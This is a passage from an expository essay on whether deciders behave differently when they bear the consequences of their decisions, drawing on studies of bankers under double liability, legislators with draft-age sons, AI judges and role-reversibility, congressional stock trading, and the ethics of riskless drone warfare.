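This allowed Koudijs and colleagues to compare presidents who worked in the same county and year under the same banking rules. In some versions, they also controlled for a president's age and his age at first marriage, in case cautious men married later. Some of the variation in protection came from bereavement, since 45 per cent of the shielded presidents had remarried after a wife's death, compared with 11 per cent of the others. They found no sign that future bankers had timed their weddings to benefit from the laws,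 and controlling for family wealth did not change the result for bank borrowing.

Banks with shielded presidents took more risk before the financial panic of 1873 and did worse in the depression that followed.

| Measure | Banks with shielded presidents, compared with others in the same county |
|---|---|
| Loans and securities relative to capital, 1867 to 1873 | 9 percentage points higher (the average in 1873 was 134%) |
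| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, as a share of lending | 4 percentage points higher |
| Mortgages, which the law restricted, as a share of lending | 3 percentage points higher |
| Profits from 1873 to 1878, relative to capital | 4 percentage points lower |
| Change in deposits, 1873 to 1878 | About 12% worse |
| Change in loans, 1873 to 1878 | About 8% worse |

The effects on borrowing and later performance were strongest for presidents whose wives came from relatively wealthy families, as one would expect if the protected money caused them. However, the estimate for profits is only marginally significant, and the effect on borrowing was about half as large in the analysis of what happened after a bank changed its president.

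Bankers who might lose everything could also do harm by refusing to lend to risky but useful businesses. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this harm among 912 manufacturers in 1870. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to have steam engines, which were expensive to install, but it made no difference whether shielded presidents controlled that capital. This result is reassuring, though it covers only one technology.

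### State banks in the Great Depression

By the late 1920s, national banks had double liability everywhere, but in nine states the shareholders of state-regulated banks could lose only what they had invested. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) compared around 4,200 state banks in six of these states and in neighbouring states with double liability. They paired areas within the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve banks responded to the crisis differently, and kept only banks of similar size, because small banks failed more often.

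Between 1929 and February 1933, nearly 29 per cent of the banks with double liability closed, suspended business, sold out to another bank or raised capital to cover losses. Under limited liability, 37 per cent did. The rate of distress was thus 8.4 percentage points, or 29 per cent, higher under limited liability, and it was higher in all eight pairs of neighbouring areas. Other banking rules were not systematically laxer in the limited-liability states. Using national banks to adjust for local conditions made the estimated difference slightly larger but less certain.

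Double liability produces money only after a bank has failed, so it cannot cushion a bank against losses the way extra capital does. This makes comparing double-liability banks with limited-liability banks a fairly clean test of incentives. In 1928 the two groups looked equally safe, with similar debts and cash reserves. Aldunate and colleagues conclude that the limited-liability banks had made riskier loans, or gambled more once they began to lose money. The researchers infer these risks from the failures, since the published accounts were too coarse to show them.

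Earlier research was mixed, and one study found fewer failures under limited liability during banking crises. The newer finding deserves more weight because it rests on closer matching, and the New England results agree with it. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that liability changed how bankers behaved.

### What depositors noticed

Neither study has survey data on whether people trusted their bank, but deposits are a reasonable substitute. Federal deposit insurance did not yet exist, so anyone who left money in a bank was relying on that bank.

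Before the panic, New England banks whose presidents were shielded by the marriage laws had a ratio of deposits to capital about 10 percentage points higher than other banks. Depositors who understood the laws and cared about them should have avoided these banks, but some of the banks may have paid to attract deposits. Moody Currier, who ran a bank in New Hampshire, lost his wife in 1869 and immediately married into a prominent family, under the new law. He then raised the interest on deposits to 6 per cent, when most deposits earned nothing. Depositors began to leave after the bank reported large bad debts in 1876, and deposits fell from $440,000 to $280,000.

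During the panic, deposits fell by about 7 per cent more at banks with shielded presidents, years before banks began writing off their losses in earnest. Depositors may have considered whose money was safe, or they may have heard which banks had lent to shaky businesses. Some people seem to have been reassured by a banker's wealth without asking whether creditors could reach it. A bank examiner wrote that one Boston president controlled his board through its "blind faith in him and his reputed wealth".

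The figures from the Great Depression are also inconclusive. Surviving banks with double liability lost around 33 per cent of their deposits, and those with limited liability lost 4.5 percentage points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers also disagree about why depositors would leave limited-liability banks faster. Some think depositors with less protection monitor their bank more closely, while Aldunate and colleagues think these banks were in worse condition. Double liability also promised depositors some of their money back after a failure, so it could have reassured even people who thought bankers were equally reckless under either rule.

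Even clear evidence from deposits would show trust rather than perceived legitimacy, because nobody owes a bank obedience. Depositors can also move their money to another bank, while someone applying for a disability benefit has only one office to deal with.

### Owners then, managers now

Aldunate and colleagues suspect that double liability worked mainly because managers and directors owned so many of the shares, so the people who would pay for a failure were in a position to prevent it. Large modern banks have scattered shareholders, and their executives' shares carry limited liability, so an executive gains as the price rises but can't lose more than the shares are worth. Koudijs and colleagues cite research that found managers at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had earned more just before the collapse than they lost afterwards.

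Depositors in the 1870s also had good reason to watch their bankers, because nobody expected the government to rescue a small local bank. Depositors are less watchful today, and the historical studies can't show whether liability would therefore make less difference, or more because it would have to replace some of the scrutiny that depositors once provided.

The United States abandoned double liability soon after 1933. Many of the shareholders who had to pay during the Depression had played no part in running the failed banks and were already short of money. The rule had made banking safer, but it looked unfair to them. Federal deposit insurance and closer supervision replaced it, so insured depositors no longer had to consider how much the bank's president stood to lose.

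### Careful thought and defensive choices

A decider can also lose a reputation or a promotion. Most of the evidence on such stakes comes from psychology experiments in which people expect to justify their judgments to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research to find out when accountability reduces bias, increases it or has no effect. According to *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), the review concluded that the effect depends largely on when people learn that they will have to explain themselves and whether they know what their audience thinks.

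An official who decides disability claims will tend to look for weaknesses in her own reasoning if she knows before opening a file that she will have to explain her decision to someone whose views she doesn't know. If she knows that her manager dislikes paying claims, she can skip this scrutiny and refuse, because a refusal will be easy to defend. If she learns only after refusing that she must explain, she will probably look for arguments that she was right. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, called these responses complexity, conformity and bolstering, respectively.

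Accountability improves judgment only under fairly narrow conditions, which public life often doesn't meet. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this work, told Beck (2017) in an interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment and choice. He also pointed out that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters, whose job is to find out what the public thinks.

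Other evidence is a little more encouraging. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) covers 266 experiments and reports many desirable effects of accountability, but warns that the findings do not always carry over to public administration. In an experiment described by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, professional regulators who expected to account for their judgments recalled information more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. But *Do the Right Thing*, which put advertising professionals through a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to favour information acceptable to their colleagues and clients over the most accurate information.

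A decision is defensive when the decider chooses an option because it is easy to justify, even though she thinks another is better. One-sided penalties encourage such decisions. If the benefits official gets into trouble for paying an invalid claim but never for refusing a valid one, she has a reason to refuse even a claim that she thinks is 90 per cent likely to be valid. She takes great care to avoid the mistake that could hurt her, but not the one that denies applicants benefits they are owed.

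In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) list other ways accountability can backfire, including excessive risk aversion and putting more resources into a failing plan. They distinguish accountability for how people decide from accountability for results. Double liability is a severe version of the second, since shareholders pay when a bank fails, however prudently they ran it. Judging people by results can punish bad luck, and it also invites manipulation. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year, the managers changed the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. But judging people by their methods can turn the approved procedure into an empty ritual. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), a study of forecasters, found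 that the two approaches complement each other.

Shielded bank presidents in New England had about the same share of overdue loans as other presidents but wrote off fewer of them. Presidents with more to lose were therefore quicker to admit losses, contrary to the pattern of people clinging to failing plans. Perhaps a banker whose family could lose its savings worries less about looking foolish, and so has less reason to hide a mistake than an official who risks only embarrassment.

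### Liability that somebody else pays

A person can have a legal duty to pay and still lose very little money. Elijah Drew founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872 and owned about 15 per cent of it. He married his second wife just after Massachusetts changed its law, and she inherited $250,000 the following year. Examiners complained for years about his bookkeeping, low reserves and doubtful loans, some of which turned out to depend on property speculation in Texas. The bank collapsed in 1877, and the regulator claimed $140,000 from Drew but recovered nothing. His main asset was a heavily mortgaged hotel, and his wife, who had at first promised to support the bank, changed her mind when she saw the size of the losses.

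Drew was an extreme case, but the regulator collected only 41 per cent of what it demanded from the shareholders of failed banks in the 1870s. Every president in the New England study had the same formal liability for each share he owned. The banks differed because creditors could claim more of the family's money in some cases than in others. This suggests that deciders respond to what they expect to pay rather than to their formal liability.

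Modern organisations often protect their deciders from personal liability. An indemnity is an employer's promise to cover an employee's legal costs and damages. With directors' and officers' insurance, an insurer covers similar losses. Suppose a court orders a company director to pay £500,000 for a careless decision, and her policy covers everything above the first £10,000. She is liable for the full sum but loses only £10,000, and if the company reimburses that as well, she loses nothing. The public can also infer little about her from her willingness to accept liability. The penalty of 40 in the earlier example deterred careless deciders only because they expected to pay it themselves.

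Liability insurance and indemnification rarely remove every personal consequence of a bad decision. An insured company director may still lose her job or reputation, and policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud. Insurers can also restore some of the incentive to be careful by charging careless people more or refusing to cover them. If the company pays the premium, though, the extra charge falls on its shareholders, who may be the people the director harmed. When a public agency indemnifies its staff, taxpayers pay.

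There are still good reasons to protect deciders from personal liability. An official who could lose her house over an honest mistake has a strong reason to decide defensively, and sensible people may refuse the job. Insurance also makes victims more likely to be paid. The Eleventh Ward Bank's creditors had a claim against Drew personally but got nothing from it. They might have done better with a well-insured banker, even if the insurance had made him more reckless.

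## When deciders share the outcome, and when a stake disqualifies them

Exposure to a decision's outcome is harder to pass on to someone else than legal liability. A company can insure its directors against damages, but a legislator whose son may die in a war has no way to transfer that loss. Exposure also works without a court or regulator to enforce it. Its best-known defence is an eighteenth-century argument about why some states start more wars than others.

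### Kant on who pays for a war

In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that republics would be slow to go to war. By a republic he meant a representative government in which the people who make the laws don't also carry them out. If a war needs the citizens' consent, they will hesitate, because they would have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and take on a debt they might never clear. A monarch who treats the state as his property gives up nothing, not even his banquets, hunting or country houses, and can go to war "as on a pleasure party for the most trivial reasons".

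Kant also wanted states to stop borrowing for foreign conflicts, partly because credit makes wars easy to start. Citizens who can leave the debt to their grandchildren have less reason for caution than those who must pay for the war this year.

Kant expected a state to be more careful about going to war if those who decide also share the burdens, but he didn't claim that this would make citizens trust the state more. His argument about incentives also has a gap, because in a representative government the representatives vote on war, and most of them are too old to fight. His reasoning applies to them only if they have something of their own to lose, or if voters can make them act as though they did.

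### Legislators with sons of draft age

McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin in the Game*, tested whether a personal stake changes how legislators vote. They collected 248 votes on conscription in the United States Congress between 1917 and 1974, spanning both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They used records from the time, mostly newspaper reports, to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft, and kept the 140 votes that were clear enough. They found the ages and sexes of 5,737 children of 2,287 legislators in census records, obituaries and other biographies.

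The researchers compared legislators who had a draft-age son with legislators who had a draft-age daughter, controlling for the number of sons and the total number of children each had. For example, two senators might each have a son and a daughter, one aged 22 and the other 40. If the first senator's son and the second senator's daughter are the 22-year-olds, only the first senator has a child at risk, because only men could be drafted. Which senator has the child at risk is a matter of chance.

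Legislators voted for conscription 58 per cent of the time. Having a draft-age son lowered that rate by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. Party loyalty had an effect of about the same size, since legislators from the president's party were 11 points more likely to support the draft. The true effect of having family at risk of being drafted is probably larger than estimated, because some legislators with daughters had sons-in-law who might have to fight.

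The draft's upper age limit allowed a sharper test. Among legislators with exactly one son, support for conscription was about 19 points higher when the son had just passed the limit than when he was just below it. There was no similar difference when an only daughter passed the same age. McGuirk and his co-authors also followed individual legislators over time. A legislator was 12 to 13 points more likely to vote for conscription a year after his youngest son became too old for it than a year before.

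This recovery helps to explain why the legislators had opposed the draft. If a father with a son at risk had turned against conscription because he learned what it does to families, his opposition should have lasted after his son was safe, since what he had learned would still be true. Because it didn't last, McGuirk and colleagues conclude that the legislators were acting out of self-interest. A kinder possible reading is that a father feels other families' fear vividly only while he shares it. On either reading, exposure has to continue to keep influencing the decider.

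The effect was also narrow, since legislators with draft-age sons voted much like everybody else on measures unrelated to the draft. Kant's claim was about starting wars, so the study supports it only indirectly. Still, conscription largely determined how many troops the country could send. The researchers estimate that if every legislator had had a draft-age son, 30 of the 88 votes that conscription's supporters won would have gone the other way, including a 1970 Senate vote on a measure that would effectively have ended the draft.

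Whether the exposed legislators represented the public better is a separate matter. McGuirk and colleagues model a legislator's position as a weighted average of what the voters want, what the party wants, the legislator's own convictions and his private interest. Suppose 0 means firmly against the draft and 1 firmly for it, and he votes for it if his position is above 0.5. Give his convictions a weight of 0.4 and the other three influences 0.2 each:

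position = 0.2 × voters + 0.2 × party + 0.4 × convictions + 0.2 × private interest

His convictions are neutral, at 0.5. His private interest is also 0.5 if he has no son at risk, and 0 if he has one.

| | Voters | Party | Position with no son at risk | Position with a son at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular draft | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.56, votes for | 0.46, votes against |
| Popular draft | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56, votes for | 0.46, votes against |

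Having a draft-age son makes a legislator more likely to vote against conscription, whether or not voters support it. His vote therefore moves closer to voters' views when the draft is unpopular and further from them when it is popular. The election results fit this pattern. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were significantly less likely to win re-election. By the Cold War, when the draft had become much less popular, that disadvantage had disappeared.

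Many of the people with the most at stake could not vote, though. Most Americans under 21 could not vote until 1971, and for much of the period the army could draft men of 18 or 19. A legislator with a son that age may have represented those young men better than he represented the electorate.

The study is strong evidence that exposure changes legislators' conduct, but it doesn't show that exposure increases public trust. Nobody asked the public whether it had more faith in legislators whose sons might have to fight, and many voters probably didn't know which legislators those were. The closest evidence of public opinion comes from the First World War elections, in which the exposed legislators did worse, presumably because of how they had voted.

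### What a draft does to public support for war

Kant's prediction about ordinary citizens is easier to test, because researchers can ask people whether they would support a war fought with conscripts. Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, did this in a survey experiment with Americans and found that conscription clearly lowered support. The result held in several settings, and they traced it to self-interest.

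The Vietnam draft lottery was a test with real stakes. In December 1969 the US government began drawing birthdays to decide the order in which it would draft young men. The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011) quotes the political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, who found that men with low numbers became more opposed to the war and voted more for Democrats than men whose high numbers protected them from the draft. Traces of this difference remained in interviews from the 1990s, and whether the men had served did not explain it.

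Self-interest may explain less about the wider public. *Citizens to Soldiers* (Blankshain, Cohn and Kriner, 2022) also found that people were less willing to support a military operation if they expected a draft. But calling up the reserves did not reduce support, even though it too should have suggested a bigger war that touched more families. Support was lower among people who expected more casualties, but not among those who expected to make a personal sacrifice. Blankshain and colleagues suspect that norms and values account for part of the reaction to a draft. Their finding is compatible with the lottery result, because the lottery study followed young men in immediate danger, whereas most adults in a national survey would never be called up.

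Fairness seems to be one of these values. Peace Science Digest's *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support* summarises two experiments by Kriner and Shen (2016), who described a threatened North Korean invasion of South Korea to one sample and a terrorist attack on an American base to another. Mentioning a draft generally reduced support for military action. When respondents also read that the draft would spread the sacrifice more equally across society, support partly recovered among Democrats but not among Republicans. A more equal draft doesn't reduce the total sacrifice a war requires, so these Democrats apparently cared about who would make it. Some poorer respondents may also have reasoned that their own families would be safer.

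People also seem to care whether those who bear the danger accept it. Krebs, Ralston and colleagues report in *Do Soldiers Get a Say?* that earlier research found Americans' support for an operation depends partly on whether they believe the soldiers favour it.

Countries with conscription don't appear to start fewer conflicts, although they should if a draft makes the public more reluctant to fight. Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, examined 177 states between 1816 and 2011 and found no association between conscription and restraint. If anything, states with conscription were more likely to start a conflict. States that feel threatened may both draft soldiers and fight more, so a draft may still sometimes hold a government back, but the finding makes a large restraining effect hard to believe.

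One reason may be that a draft often exposes few people. Margulies notes that Denmark conscripts only about 6.5 per cent of the men in each age group. During the Vietnam War, more than 57 per cent of eligible American men legally avoided service. Student deferments and similar exemptions tended to protect families with more political influence.

A government that controls who is exposed to danger can also choose the people whose anger will hurt it least. Atkinson et al. found that, before the draft lottery, American deaths in Vietnam were 32 per cent higher in counties with uncompetitive elections than in counties with close ones. After the lottery removed that choice, the gap closed and total casualties dropped sharply. The United States had already begun withdrawing troops, so the closing gap is better evidence of the lottery's effect than the drop in casualties. In riskless warfare, where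 the people using lethal force face no physical danger from those they attack, a government would not even have to choose whom to expose.

### The judge who could be the defendant

A legislator with a draft-age son may suffer from the measure he votes for. A juror in a theft trial has no such stake in the verdict, but she lives under the same law, and another jury could one day try her. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that this possibility matters, and calls a judgment role-reversible when the person making it is vulnerable to the same kind of judgment in return.

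Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on democratic equality. If the people who judge could never be judged, they would be a separate class ruling everyone else. When judge and defendant could change places, the judge has reason to think "there but for the grace of God", and the community can regard the verdict as a form of self-rule. They think this is among the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't claim that juries arose because of it.

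An AI judge fails this test. A court could order the software deleted, but that isn't the punishment the software imposes on defendants, and software can't lose years of its life in prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that some judgments should stay human even if machines produce better results by every measure. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle.

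In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in another way. For example, human judges who were exempt from the law might be lenient towards their own class and callous towards everyone else, and subjecting them to the law guards against that. Software belongs to no privileged class, so it may not need the same safeguard, though it can have other biases.

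Another reply is that the software is not the decider, because the legislature that sets up an AI court keeps authority over it. Legislators could appear before that court as defendants, so they would be governing themselves much as they do when they pass a criminal law. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that self-rule, as they understand it, happens in the act of judging. Approving a system years in advance is different from looking at a particular defendant and knowing that one could be in her place. This answer is persuasive if mercy matters because of who grants it. But if mercy matters because some people deserve a lighter sentence, a system that reliably gave them one would do just as well.

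Human judges don't always pass the role-reversibility test either. An immigration judge who is a citizen can order a deportation but can't be deported, and a well-paid judge who owns her house is very unlikely to face eviction for unpaid rent. Few people conclude that these judges have no right to decide. Role-reversibility therefore seems to be one consideration in favour of a judge's normative legitimacy, and to matter more in criminal trials than in routine disputes. Whether its absence also lowers perceived legitimacy is an empirical question.

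### Deciders who must have no stake

Someone who might one day be a defendant can sit on a jury, but she would be dismissed if the defendant were her brother. The principle is that nobody may be a judge in his own case. Kant had this principle in mind when he complained that warring states are judges in their own cases.

The US Supreme Court applied the principle to money in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). The mayor of an Ohio village tried people accused of breaking the Prohibition laws and received a fee, $12 in Tumey's case, only when he convicted them. The Court overturned Tumey's conviction because the arrangement would tempt an ordinary person to convict. It did not decide whether the mayor had actually been biased, and the strength of the evidence against Tumey made no difference.

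Judges are also largely free from liability. In the United States, people generally can't sue a judge for damages over a judicial decision, even a terrible one. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. He held no hearing and appointed no lawyer for the girl, who believed that surgeons were removing her appendix. After she married, she learned the truth and sued. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the judge was immune.

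The case for immunity is that almost every lawsuit has a loser. If losers could sue the judge, the judge would have a reason to favour whichever side was richer or more litigious. One-sided penalties encourage similar defensive decisions elsewhere. Legal systems instead hold judges accountable through written reasons and appeals, which can correct a mistake while leaving the judge with very little liability. These safeguards failed the girl in Indiana completely, because she could not appeal against an order she didn't know about.

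Central bankers are insulated for a different reason. A government facing an election gains from cheap credit before the vote, while much of the resulting inflation arrives afterward. Businesses and unions that expect this will raise prices and seek higher wages in advance, so the country may get inflation without extra jobs. Many countries therefore give control of interest rates to officials who don't have to win elections. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term, and the law forbids them to take instructions from governments.

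Independence removes central bankers' stake in the next election but not their other stakes. They pay the same prices as other shoppers. Their jobs can also be at stake. A 1989 law in New Zealand allowed the government to dismiss the head of its central bank for doing too little to meet the inflation target. Private investments are more troublesome. In 2021 the presidents of two regional Federal Reserve banks left their posts after news reports about their personal trading, and the Federal Reserve then barred its senior officials from buying individual shares.

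Judges and central bankers are a serious problem for any simple theory that deciders have authority only if they bear the consequences of their decisions. They can send people to prison or make mortgages unaffordable while risking very little themselves, and the usual justification of their power depends on their having no stake that could influence them.

### Legislators who trade shares

Members of the US Congress may own shares in companies that their decisions affect. In *Knowledge of Politician Stock Trading Reduces Congressional Legitimacy*, Alam and Rai (2025) tested what happens when the public learns about members' trading. They randomly divided 506 US citizens into two groups. One read a nonpartisan report about members who had made higher-than-expected profits from shares in 2024. The other read neutral information about which colleges members had attended, according to the Rady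 School of Management's *Congressional Stock Trading Severely Undermines Public Trust and Compliance with the Law*.

People who read about the trades trusted Congress less and thought it more corrupt. They considered its laws less fair and were less willing to obey them. In the statistical analysis, lower perceived legitimacy fully accounted for these last two effects. The effect appeared among both Democrats and Republicans.

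Readers might simply have envied the profits, so Alam and Rai ran another experiment with 664 people. It described a fictional Congressman Brown who made a million dollars from questionable trades in one version and lost a million in another. Participants who read either version rated him as more corrupt and less legitimate than the control group did, and they were less willing to follow his laws. Alam told KPBS (2025) that people objected to lawmakers using inside knowledge for private gain when they were supposed to represent the public.

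Congressman Brown's loss was far larger than the pay cuts and forgone comforts that make leaders look sincere, yet it did nothing to restore his standing. He lost the money trying to enrich himself, so the loss was no evidence that he cared about the public. A loss leads people to trust a decider only if they can see it as a result of serving them.

This is some of the most direct evidence about a decider's stake and perceived legitimacy, because the researchers measured legitimacy itself and assigned the information at random. But participants only said what they would do, and nobody observed whether they later broke any laws. The analysis of why they became less willing to obey is weaker than the main result, because the researchers varied what people read and could not separately vary how legitimate participants thought Congress was.

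The public may also judge Congress too harshly. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* describes mixed evidence on whether politicians beat the market. *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that a very small group of congressional leaders is far better than other members at turning political information into gains. If so, reports about a few leaders may be damaging the standing of several hundred colleagues.

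For years the main remedy was disclosure, but in the experiment, telling people about the trades lowered legitimacy. *A Legislative Shift in Ethics Reform* (2025) describes a turn towards prohibition. The Restore Trust in Congress Act, introduced in the House in September 2025, would stop lawmakers from owning or trading shares in individual companies. In a 2023 survey, 86 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans supported a ban on share trading by members of Congress.

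According to the Rady School of Management, the researchers suggest that such reforms could act as credibility-enhancing displays. That seems half right. Members who vote to give up a profitable freedom do show something about themselves. But once a ban binds everyone, compliance no longer separates honest members from dishonest ones, and the ban would work mainly by removing the temptation. A member who sold her shares before any law required it would give much better evidence of her motives.

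### Which stakes align a decider with the public

Legislators' draft-age sons and share portfolios have more in common than the public reaction to share trading suggests, because both create a private interest that could change a legislator's vote. McGuirk told Tufts Now that his study doesn't prove that lobbyists' money sways legislators, but does prove that private incentives can. The important difference is whether the incentive aligns with the interests of the people the decision affects.

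| Decider and stake | If the decision hurts the people it affects | If it helps them |
|---|---|---|
| Councillor who rides the bus | She waits longer too | Her journey improves too |
| Legislator with a draft-age son, voting on the draft | His son may have to fight too | His son is safer too |
| Mayor paid for each conviction | He earns a fee for convicting an innocent person | He earns nothing for acquitting one |
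| Legislator with shares in a drug company, voting on drug prices | She gains when patients pay more | She may lose when they pay less |

A stake that gives a decider the same goal as the public can still be the wrong size. A landowner whose farm will flood unless the council builds a wall shares his neighbours' danger. But if his farm is worth fifty times as much as any of their houses, he may vote for a wall that costs the town more than it saves. Holdings spread across the whole economy are safer for this reason. A legislator whose savings are in a fund that tracks the entire stock market gains little from favouring one company, although she still has more in common with other investors than with people who own no shares.

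The decider must also be unable to escape the loss when things go wrong. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance mentions media reports of trades that members of Congress made after closed-door briefings on Covid. A legislator who can sell her shares after a private warning of a crash avoids the loss that other shareholders are about to take, so her stake gives them no protection. A father can't get rid of his son's draft eligibility in the same way, though a well-connected one might find the son a safe post in the National Guard.

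A decider's interests can't align with those of everyone affected when those people want opposite things. If a landlord sues a tenant, a judge who benefits when the tenant wins is a worse judge for the landlord. Courts deal almost entirely with disputes like this, which is why they exclude judges with a stake in the case but not judges who merely live under the same laws. Decisions about bus routes and wars also divide people, but the burdens fall on large groups, and a decider can share a group's burden without taking one person's side against another.

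By this reasoning, a machine with no interests of its own is better suited to choosing between rivals than to imposing burdens on the public. In 2025 Albania named an AI system as a minister to choose between companies bidding for public contracts, and its prime minister stressed that the system could not take bribes. But a machine deciding who must fight, or which bus route to cut, would have nothing in common with the people affected, because it has no interests. The officials who commission it and the company that sells it would still have stakes, and those could favor any outcome.

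## The argument that killing without risk loses its justification

A legislator who votes for war has something to lose if his son is of draft age, and so does the soldier who fights in it. In riskless warfare, even the soldier is safe. The crew of an American armed drone may sit in Nevada, watch a man in Yemen on a screen, and kill him with a missile though he cannot hit back. Some philosophers and lawyers think this kind of killing needs a different justification from ordinary killing in war, and may not have one.

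The argument is about normative legitimacy, in this case the right to kill. It mainly concerns the danger to the crew, but the decider is the president or commander who orders the strike, and he would probably be far from the fighting even in a conventional war.

### Kahn's argument from mutual danger

The American legal scholar Paul Kahn made the argument in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), three years after NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without losing anyone in combat. It starts from the puzzle of why a soldier who kills an enemy soldier in an ordinary war is not a murderer, when someone who deliberately kills a stranger usually is. The enemy soldier's personal guilt can't explain the difference, because most soldiers have never wronged the people they shoot at and are fighting on their leaders' orders. The guilt of the enemy's government can't explain it either, because the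 traditional rules give soldiers on both sides the same permission to kill, and hold them responsible for how they fight but not for the war itself.

According to Kahn, opposing soldiers may kill each other because each threatens the other, so both are defending themselves. Kaempf points out in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* that this reasoning also explains why soldiers may not kill civilians or prisoners, who are unarmed and threaten nobody.

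If one side can kill from a place the other side can't reach, its soldiers are in no danger. They can't claim to be defending themselves, so they lose the permission to kill that depended on self-defence. Killing might still be justified on another ground, and the closest is the one police officers rely on, which is what a particular person has done or is about to do. Police need evidence about the individual, whereas in war a uniform is enough to make someone a target. Police may shoot in an emergency, but otherwise they must try to make an arrest.

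Kahn calls this a paradox because armies have good reasons to protect their own soldiers, but complete success would remove their justification for killing. Henriksen and Ringsmose use his idea to explain why many people, including members of the armed forces, accept that drones are useful and legally defensible but still feel uncomfortable about them.

Whether the rules of war or of policing apply makes a large practical difference. In *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* (2016), the political philosopher Michael Walzer compares three places. In Afghanistan in 2002, American forces could rightly attack a van full of al-Qaeda militants, but in Philadelphia the police would have to arrest the same men and give them lawyers. Yemen, where the United States did attack such a van in 2002, was neither a war zone nor a place where anyone could easily make an arrest. Kahn (2011) describes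 the resulting confusion, in which the target appears sometimes as an enemy and sometimes as a criminal. This confusion benefits a government, which can choose targets by the permissive standards of war while its drone crews face less danger than many police officers do.

Kaempf thinks a military in this position should either expose its soldiers to more risk or stop killing, by using non-lethal weapons or arresting its enemies. He doubts that the United States will do either. Exposing soldiers to more risk would also be a strange remedy, because more of them would die and the people they attacked would be no safer.

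The argument is also hard to reconcile with ordinary warfare. If soldiers could justifiably kill only those who threatened them personally, much of what armies did long before drones would have been unjustified. During the First World War, the poet Robert Graves had an enemy soldier in his sights who was taking a bath. He chose not to shoot, though the laws of war would have allowed it. Armies also bomb barracks and ambush supply convoys, often killing people who pose no danger to the attackers at that moment.

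### Renic on danger between whole forces

Neil Renic's book *Asymmetric Killing* (2020) avoids this problem with a condition Renic calls structural reciprocal risk, which applies to the two forces as wholes. A recruit asleep in his barracks threatens nobody, but the condition is met because he belongs to a force that threatens the attacker's force. IFSH's *Asymmetric Killing*, a German peace research institute's summary of the book, describes the book's subject as violence by a side that faces almost no physical risk "across the full scope of a conflict zone".

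| Killing | Does the person killed endanger the killer? | Do the two forces endanger each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Two infantry units exchange fire | Yes | Yes |
| A sniper shoots a soldier who is bathing | Not at that moment | Yes |
| A drone crew fires on fighters who are attacking its side's troops | No | Yes |
| A drone crew kills a suspected militant in a country where its side has no troops | No | Hardly at all |

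Renic challenges only the last of these. Snipers and bomber crews also caused moral alarm when they first appeared, but they usually fought alongside comrades whom the enemy could attack.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, by Paul Vicars, a fellow of the US Air War College, explains why Renic thinks the problem affects every major theory of killing in war. Conventional theories such as Walzer's allow uniformed soldiers to kill one another as members of opposing classes. Revisionists, led by Jeff McMahan, ask what each individual has done to become a legitimate target, though they usually arrive at much the same targets. Contractarians treat the rules of war as a bargain in which both sides limit their violence to avoid total war. Renic argues that all of these theories assume two forces that can hurt each other. This is clearest in the contractarian theory, because a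 side that can't do harm has little to offer in a bargain.

Vicars objects that Renic has confused the rules of war with the definition of war. If strikes by drones alone don't count as war, then the rules of war don't apply to them and are as coherent as before. He notes that President Obama and his officials defended strikes on individuals by saying that they posed a direct and significant threat, which is closer to a policing argument. Vicars seems right that the rules survive. But he thereby concedes that the United States must justify each killing separately and can't simply say that it is at war, which is the point that matters most to people living under drones.

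Christian Enemark suggests a looser test in *Moralities of Drone Violence*. He counts violence as war if both sides face some physical risk, however small, including a bomber crew's risk of crashing or a submariner's risk of drowning. Drone crews face neither risk, but he thinks their violence can still count as war if they are protecting people on the ground from immediate danger and share that danger in sympathy. His point about protection is persuasive, but it is less clear why a bomber crew's chance of crashing should matter, since the people below have done nothing to cause it.

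Renic also warns that fighters who can't reach soldiers will attack civilians instead. Henriksen and Ringsmose cite a similar argument by the philosopher Suzy Killmister, who holds that a state under remote attack can surrender, attack enemy civilians, or attack civilians who help run the enemy's weapons. Vicars replies that the attacks on civilians may have come first, because the United States used drones against groups that were already killing civilians. He sees no reason to think such groups would give up terrorism if American soldiers came within range.

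### Why safety might not matter

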